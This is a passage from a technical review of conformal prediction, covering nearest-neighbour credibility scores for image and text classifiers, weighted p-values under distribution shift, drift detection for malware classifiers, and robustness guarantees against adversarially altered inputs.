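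*CONFINE* (Huang, Lala and Jha, 2024) uses a single layer. Its score applies the nearest-neighbour ratio from the flower example to a network's features, using the average distances to the k nearest training examples with the same label and the k nearest with other labels. For one image of fat tissue, the neighbours with the correct label were about 0.03 away, the others were more than 0.2 away, and the credibility was 0.77. For an image that the method misclassified, both kinds of neighbour were 0.12 to 0.17 away, and the credibility was 0.045.

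*CONFINE* raised accuracy on tissue images from 90.7% to 94.2%, and on organ scans from 91.8% to 94.8%. Huang and colleagues chose the layer and k by accuracy on the test images, so these gains are somewhat overstated. They could compare the method with DkNN on only one of their six data sets, because DkNN ran out of memory on the other five.

Coverage on the tissue images fell far below 1 − ε with the second-to-last layer. The original training and test sets contain different patients. Shuffling all the images and splitting them again restored the intended coverage. This confirms that the difference in patients caused the failure, but a hospital will use such a system on new patients, so the first result is the relevant one.

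Coverage was also slightly too low on CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues suggest that the features from that layer are not fully exchangeable, but a fixed network cannot cause this because it processes all examples in the same way. A more likely cause is that *CONFINE* takes its calibration examples from the labelled training data. If the network has learned from those examples, their scores are too low, and new examples look too strange by comparison.

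Vellore and Jha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, apply the same ratio to text classifiers and call their method CONFIDE. They tested it on four BERT-family models with 4 million to 355 million parameters, much smaller than current language models. For each text, the method uses either the numbers attached to a special summary token or those of all tokens together. Like *CONFINE*, it removes misclassified examples from the pool of possible neighbours. It keeps them in the calibration set, because removing them would discard some of the strangest calibration scores and make the test reject too many difficult but genuine texts.

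The gains were usually small. In paraphrase recognition, accuracy rose from 70.1% to 73.0% for the smallest model and from 88.2% to 88.5% for a larger one. On one reading task, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 43.0%.

Some of the gains also hide poor results for the rarer label. The smallest model's accuracy at judging whether sentences are grammatical rose from 58.6% to 69.0%, but the prediction sets never included the correct label for ungrammatical sentences once ε was above 0.25. On yes-or-no questions, the method answered "yes" to 906 of the 1,237 questions whose answer was "no". Credibility was little help in detecting this, averaging 0.58 on these questions and 0.65 on those whose answer was "yes". Class-conditional p-values reduced the imbalance but did not remove it, although they should have if the data were exchangeable. Vellore and Jha are therefore right to recommend checking each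 class separately.

Studies differ on which layer to use. Dziedzic and colleagues gave nearly all the weight to the last one, *CONFINE* usually worked best with the layer just before the final classification step, and CONFIDE often did best with early or middle layers. The best choice seems to depend on the network and the task, so a user has to choose the layer using data kept separate from the calibration data. The tests of *CONFINE* and CONFIDE used only inputs from known classes, so they do not show how many unsupported inputs the two methods would catch.

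*Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) applies the idea to large language models, where there is no fixed list of labels. The model generates several candidate answers to a question, and the method keeps those whose scores, based on the model's internal layers, pass a threshold set using questions with known answers. If the new question is exchangeable with those questions, the kept answers are meant to include a correct one with probability at least 1 − ε. This is possible only if the model generates a correct candidate often enough. If none of its candidates is correct for 20% of questions, no way of choosing among them can reach 90% coverage.

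## Shifted data and inputs chosen by an attacker

Every guarantee so far assumes that the new input is exchangeable with the calibration set. If it is not, true labels can get low p-values too often, so prediction sets omit them more often than ε allows and the credibility rule rejects too many genuine inputs. Combining models does not solve the problem, because merging functions allow any dependence between p-values but still require each one to be valid, and recalibration uses the same outdated examples.

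Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, point out that coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the old and new data sources. This distance is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two sources. If it is 0.05, sets with 95% coverage on the old data have at least 90% coverage on the new data. However, users rarely know the distance.

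A better remedy depends on what has changed. A post office might start to receive more envelopes and fewer forms, which changes the mix of inputs. It might expand into a region where people write a 1 that looks like other people's 7, which changes the link between image and label. Or someone might alter an image to make the classifier misread it.

### When the mix of inputs changes

Under covariate shift, some kinds of input become more or less common, but any given input still has the same chance of each label. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the guarantee by weighting the calibration examples. The weight w(x) is the density ratio, which is how common inputs like x are in the new data divided by how common they were in the old data. The weighted conformal p-value of label y is

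p(y) = (w(x) + total weight of the calibration examples that score at least as high) / (w(x) + total weight of all calibration examples).

If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

Suppose the old mail was 80% forms and 20% envelopes, and the new mail is 40% forms and 60% envelopes. A form then has weight 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and an envelope has weight 0.6/0.2 = 3. The 19 calibration images, with scores from 0.1 to 1.9, come from 15 forms and four envelopes. The envelope digits are messier and score 1.2, 1.6, 1.8 and 1.9. A new digit on an envelope scores 1.85 for its correct label. Its ordinary p-value is (1 + 1)/20 = 0.10, so a test at ε = 0.10 rejects the correct label. Its weighted p-value is (3 + 3)/(3 + 7.5 + 12) = 0.27, so the weighted test keeps the label.

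The proof changes only one step of the earlier argument. Suppose we know all 20 examples but not which one is new. Under exchangeability, each has probability 1/20 of being the new one. After the shift, each envelope is six times as likely as each form to be the new one, so the probabilities are proportional to the weights. The weighted p-value is the sum of these probabilities over the examples that look at least as strange as the new one.

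Weighting lets a few heavy examples dominate the comparison, which reduces the effective number of calibration examples. A common estimate of that number is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 19.5²/39.75, or about 9.6, which is about half of the 19 images.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a coverage target of 90%. Ordinary prediction intervals covered 90.2% of test values from the original mix, but only 82.2% after the mix changed. Weighting with the true density ratio raised this to 90.8%. Coverage varied more between random splits of the data than it did without a shift, because the effective sample was smaller.

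### Estimating the density ratio

Users seldom know the density ratio, but they can estimate it from unlabelled inputs, for example by training a classifier to tell new inputs from calibration inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability of 0.75 of being new, the weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so the two groups need not be equally large. In the wing experiment, weights from two such classifiers each gave average coverage of 91.0%. One of the classifiers, a random forest, sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which would make the weight infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues therefore kept its probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99.

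That experiment had only five input features, and the classifiers could easily learn the shift. Bad estimates of the weights can greatly reduce coverage. Wang and Goel cite a bound by Lei and Candès, which limits the expected loss of coverage to the average absolute error of the weights over the old data. If the post office believes that envelopes make up 40% of the new mail when they make up 60%, its weights are 0.75 and 2 instead of 0.5 and 3. Their average error is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4, so the bound allows a loss of 40 percentage points. Comparing the assumed and actual mixes directly lowers the limit to 20 points, which still allows a nominal coverage of 95% to fall to 75%.

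Very large weights are a problem even when they are correct, because one calibration example can then determine the threshold. Wang and Goel cap the weights at B while learning them. The true weights average 1 over the old data, so if the capped weights average 0.97, the cap lowers coverage by about three percentage points. The user compensates by raising the coverage target by three points, plus a margin for estimation error.

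A test of this method used photographs from wildlife cameras, with 182 possible labels and a target coverage of 80%. Each of 30 trials used 20 familiar camera locations for calibration and 20 new ones for testing. Ordinary conformal prediction fell well short of the target. Weighting without a limit reached 80% on average, but limiting the weights kept individual trials closer to the target. But when the limit B was set to 40 or 80, coverage fell clearly below 80%.

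*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) shows that for large samples, the coverage error depends on the average squared weight rather than the largest weight. For the post office this average is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 9 = 2, which matches the halved effective sample. If the average is finite, the coverage error for a given calibration set shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. If the average is infinite, the error shrinks more slowly, and in one family of shifts halving it takes eight times as much data. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) provides guarantees for the calibration set at hand by running the weighted method at a stricter level.

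Weighting also makes it harder to guarantee a false discovery rate when testing many inputs. Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, show that weighted p-values can lack the positive dependence assumed in the proof for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The procedure still kept the false discovery rate below its target in all their experiments, but only their modified version comes with a proof for weighted p-values. If no estimated weight is wrong by more than a factor of 1.2, the modified version's false discovery rate is at most 1.2² = 1.44 times the target, or 14.4% for a target of 10%.

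*CONFHIT* (Laghuvarapu, Jin and Sun, 2026) uses weighted p-values to test whether a batch of computer-generated molecules contains at least one active molecule. The same calculation can test whether a batch contains at least one outlier. The weight of a batch is the product of its members' weights, so errors in those weights multiply. If ten molecules each have a true weight of 1 but an estimated weight of 1.2, the batch gets a weight of about 6.2 instead of 1.

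### Weights can hide unsupported inputs

The density ratio is finite only where the input had some chance of appearing in the old data. An input unlike anything in the old data has a huge or infinite weight. The weighted p-value can't fall below w(x) divided by the total weight, so such an input gets a high p-value for every label, however strange its scores are.

In the postal example, a letter K on a form can get a p-value as low as 0.5/20 = 0.025, but on an envelope the minimum is 3/22.5 = 0.13. At ε = 0.05, the program rejects the K on the form and keeps all the labels for the K on the envelope. If the post office estimated weights from the images themselves, using a batch with many letters, the weighting would treat the letters as a legitimate change in the mix. A K might then get a weight of 1,000, which would make all its p-values at least 0.98.

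Jin and Candès suggest a way around this for outlier detection. The user names the features whose distribution may change and tests only whether the rest of the input fits, given those features. A bank could let its mix of customers change and still flag a transaction that is unusual for the type of customer making it. The post office would base the weights on the type of mail rather than the shape of the character.

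### When the link between input and label changes

The mix of labels can also change while each class keeps its usual appearance, which is called label shift. If 7s become twice as common but look the same, class-conditional p-values remain valid without weights, because they compare a proposed 7 only with known 7s. The p-values lose this guarantee if the appearance of each class changes too.

A harder case is when the same input gets a different label than before. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* tested prediction sets on photographs of skin conditions, which doctors often diagnose differently. The sets were calibrated for 72% coverage of the diagnosis that won a vote among the doctors, but coverage of the doctors' individual opinions fell short by 10% on average. The photographs had not changed, so a density ratio would have been 1 everywhere and weighting would have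 had no effect.

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) handles gradual change with weights that the user fixes in advance, for example higher ones for recent examples. The method replaces exchangeability with the assumption that the heavily weighted examples come from nearly the same source as the new one. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains that a weighted total variation distance bounds the loss of coverage, even if nobody can specify the drift exactly. But a user who cannot measure the drift cannot calculate the bound.

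### Malware that changes over time

Malware detectors face all these changes at once, because attackers keep altering their malware to avoid detection. In *Transcend*, Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017) studied Android and Windows malware and used conformal p-values to raise an alarm before a classifier starts making consistently poor decisions.

Transcend keeps the classifier's own answer and uses the p-value only to decide whether to trust it. It works as follows:

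1. The classifier labels a new program as malicious or benign.
2. Transcend ranks the program's nonconformity score among those of known programs with that label.
3. If the resulting p-value is below the threshold for that label, the program goes into quarantine, where an analyst can examine it.

A search over known programs that the classifier did not train on picks the pair of thresholds that best separates correct answers from mistakes without rejecting too many programs. Instead of exchangeability, the method assumes that mistakes will continue to have low p-values. This assumption is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee an error rate.

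In *Transcending Transcend*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) found two weaknesses in Transcend. It retrained the classifier once for every training example, which they estimated would take 1.9 years of processor time on their data. Its Android test also joined two separate collections to imitate drift, which made the drift unusually easy to detect.

Their own test used 232,848 benign and 26,387 malicious Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They trained and calibrated on apps from 2014 and tested on each of the following 48 months. The classifier was a linear support vector machine whose inputs were the permissions, web addresses and other components each app contained. They chose thresholds to maximise the F1 score of the accepted apps while rejecting less than 15% of the calibration apps. The F1 score penalises both missed malware and false alarms.

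They compared three faster designs. The first holds out a tenth of the training data at a time and pools the p-values. The second uses a single calibration set. The third keeps ten classifiers, each with its own calibration set, and accepts an answer if more than half of them accept it. The table shows the average F1 score over the 48 months.

| Design | No rejection | Accepted apps, using p-values | Accepted apps, using p-values and confidence | Accepted apps, using the classifier's probabilities |
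|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled p-values | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Single calibration set | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Vote of ten | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.53 |

Without rejection, the classifier became worse than random guessing in less than a year. When p-values were used to reject apps, the first two designs kept the F1 score of accepted apps above 0.8 for two years. Using the classifier's own probabilities to reject apps helped little. The design with a single calibration set used 11.5 hours of processor time, about a quarter as much as the pooled design.

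For the first two designs, the F1 score of the rejected apps was 0 in every month, which means the classifier would have missed all the rejected malware. The score doesn't show that the classifier would have misclassified every rejected app, as Barbero and colleagues conclude at one point, because F1 ignores benign apps that are correctly classified. The classifier may have labeled some of the rejected benign apps correctly, and checking those takes an analyst just as much time as checking the misclassified ones.

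The programs quarantined about 26 apps a day on average, while an average company can check an estimated 80. This comparison depends on the sample size, since a company that receives ten times as many apps would have to check about ten times as many. The share of rejected apps rose from year to year as the classifier aged, so quarantine can delay retraining but not replace it.

The approach also worked on other files. On Windows programs from 2017, it rejected more files when unfamiliar malware suddenly surged in one month, and it didn't make more mistakes. On PDF files from a five-week period with little drift, it raised the F1 score of accepted files to 1.0 in most test periods.

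Barbero and colleagues also tried a method that uses conformal prediction to produce the answer itself, and found that it couldn't separate drifting apps from others. They attribute this to the method's reliance on exchangeability. But the method also used a different classifier and score, so the comparison doesn't show whether exchangeability was the cause.

They interpret low credibility as a high probability that an app has drifted, but credibility is a p-value, which doesn't give that probability. Their score for the Android classifier, the negative distance from the boundary, also has the flaw shown by the 20 cm flower. New malware that falls far on the benign side of the boundary would get a high p-value and be accepted.

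### When someone alters the input

An attacker who alters an image chooses the change for its effect on the classifier, so the altered image is not exchangeable with the calibration set. DkNN often gave altered images low credibility, but it is not guaranteed to do so. Robust conformal prediction provides a guarantee by assuming that the original image was exchangeable with the calibration set and that the altered image is within a fixed distance r of the original, by a measure the user chooses.

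The program receives only the altered image. For each label, it finds the lowest score of any image within distance r of the received one, and keeps the label if that score is at most the usual threshold. The original image lies within that distance, so the lowest score for the true label is no higher than the original image's score for that label. The original image's score exceeds the threshold with probability at most ε, as before. The robust set therefore contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε, whichever change of size at most r the attacker makes.

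The prediction sets grow because the program lowers the scores of false labels as well as true ones. In the digit example, scores are distances between features, so moving an image's features by at most 0.6 changes each score by at most 0.6. The clear 4 scored 2.4 as a 9, above the threshold of 1.9. Its lowest possible score as a 9 is 1.8, which is below the threshold, so its prediction set grows from {4} to {4, 9}.

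The difficulty is to find such a limit for a real network, where a tiny change in the pixels can move the features a long way. Gendler and colleagues proposed a solution in 2022 based on randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the image and records how often the copies give a certain result. Two nearby images have largely overlapping clouds of noisy copies, so these shares can't differ much, whatever the network does. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and a share p of the copies gives the result, the share for any image within distance r is at least

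Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For p = 0.90 and r/σ = 0.28, the share can fall no lower than 0.84.

More recent work reduces the computation. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) converts each noisy copy's score to a yes or no, so one limit works for every image. It also covers inputs made of zeros and ones, such as the list of components in an app, by flipping some of the digits at random. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one noisy copy of each image. It reports that ordinary sets calibrated on clean images lose their coverage when the test images are altered.

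With one noisy copy, the limit applies to the overall error rate, not to each image's score. The user calibrates on noisy copies of clean images at a stricter level, chosen to keep the error rate below 5% even after the worst permitted change. The table gives this level and the smallest calibration set that still lets the program reject a label.

| Permitted change relative to the noise (r/σ) | Level needed for 95% robust coverage | Calibration examples needed |
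|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 19 |
| 0.28 | 2.7% | 36 |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 62 |
| 1 | 0.41% | 244 |

More noise allows a less strict level, which shrinks the prediction sets, but it also makes the images harder to classify, which enlarges them. Since a proof guarantees the coverage, the main measure of a robust method's quality is how small its sets are.

### Approving stable answers

A program can also respond to possible tampering by giving an answer only when small changes to the input could not have altered it. The standard way to check this with randomized smoothing takes about 2,000 runs of the network per image. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the check with a rule that takes less computation, such as approving an answer when the network's top score is high enough. They calibrate the rule so that the program approves a changed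 answer for at most 5% of inputs. The calibration images need no labels, but the unaltered version of each new image must be exchangeable with them. The attacker also must not know the random noise in advance.

On ImageNet, for changes of up to r = 0.14 with σ = 0.5, the standard check approved 70.1% of images. The faster rule approved 56.1% and required 51 runs per image, 50 of them to choose the label. Its measured false approval rate was 2.3%. Using the standard check only on images that the faster rule rejected raised the approved share to 72.4%, with 829 runs per image.

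The standard check gives the stronger guarantee, which covers each approved image separately, apart from a small chance of error in its estimates. The rule that needs less compute limits false approvals to 5% of all inputs on average. If it approves 56% of inputs, up to 5/56, or about 9%, of the approved answers could have changed.

Both methods can also accept an answer that is stable but unsupported, such as when a digit classifier reads a letter K as a 9 under every small change to the input.

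### Robust coverage conflicts with rejection

A robust prediction set includes a label if the standard set for at least one nearby image would include it. This helps keep the true label of an altered digit in the set, but it also makes an unsupported input more likely to be accepted. The table shows the prediction sets for the three example images at ε = 0.05, for different limits on how far a permitted change can move each score.

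| Largest change in a score | A (clear 4) | B (4 or 9) | C (letter K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {4} | {4, 9} | empty |
| 0.6 | {4, 9} | {4, 9} | empty |
| 2 | {4, 7, 9} | {4, 7, 9} | {9} |

In the last row, the K's score as a 9 drops from 3.8 to 1.8, just within the threshold. The K then gets the single label 9, while both genuine digits keep all three labels. A user who trusted single-label answers would accept the K as a 9 and send the clear 4 to a clerk.

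The stricter levels for one noisy copy have a similar effect. At r/σ = 1, the program rejects an input only if every label has a p-value of at most 0.41%, instead of 5%. It therefore rejects fewer genuine digits, but also fewer letters.

To reject a letter that someone has altered to look like a digit, the program must instead keep a label only if the *highest* score within the permitted distance is below the threshold. If changes can move scores by at most 0.6, this rejects every altered version of the K. But it also drops the true label of any digit that scores above 1.3. Six of the 19 calibration images do, so about a third of genuine digits would lose their true label.

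No single prediction set can do both jobs well, but a program can compute both limits and report them separately. For the clear 4 with changes of up to 0.6, the score as a 4 lies between 0.05 and 1.25, so 4 fits regardless of what the attacker did. The score as a 7 lies between 2.5 and 3.7, so 7 never fits. The score as a 9 lies between 1.8 and 3.0, a range that includes the threshold, so 9 may or may not fit. An input for which no label certainly fits could go to a clerk, even if its robust prediction set is not empty.

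All these limits apply only to small changes to an input that was originally exchangeable with the calibration set. The robust guarantee does not cover an attacker who writes a new malicious program or submits a letter K, because neither is an altered version of a genuine input.
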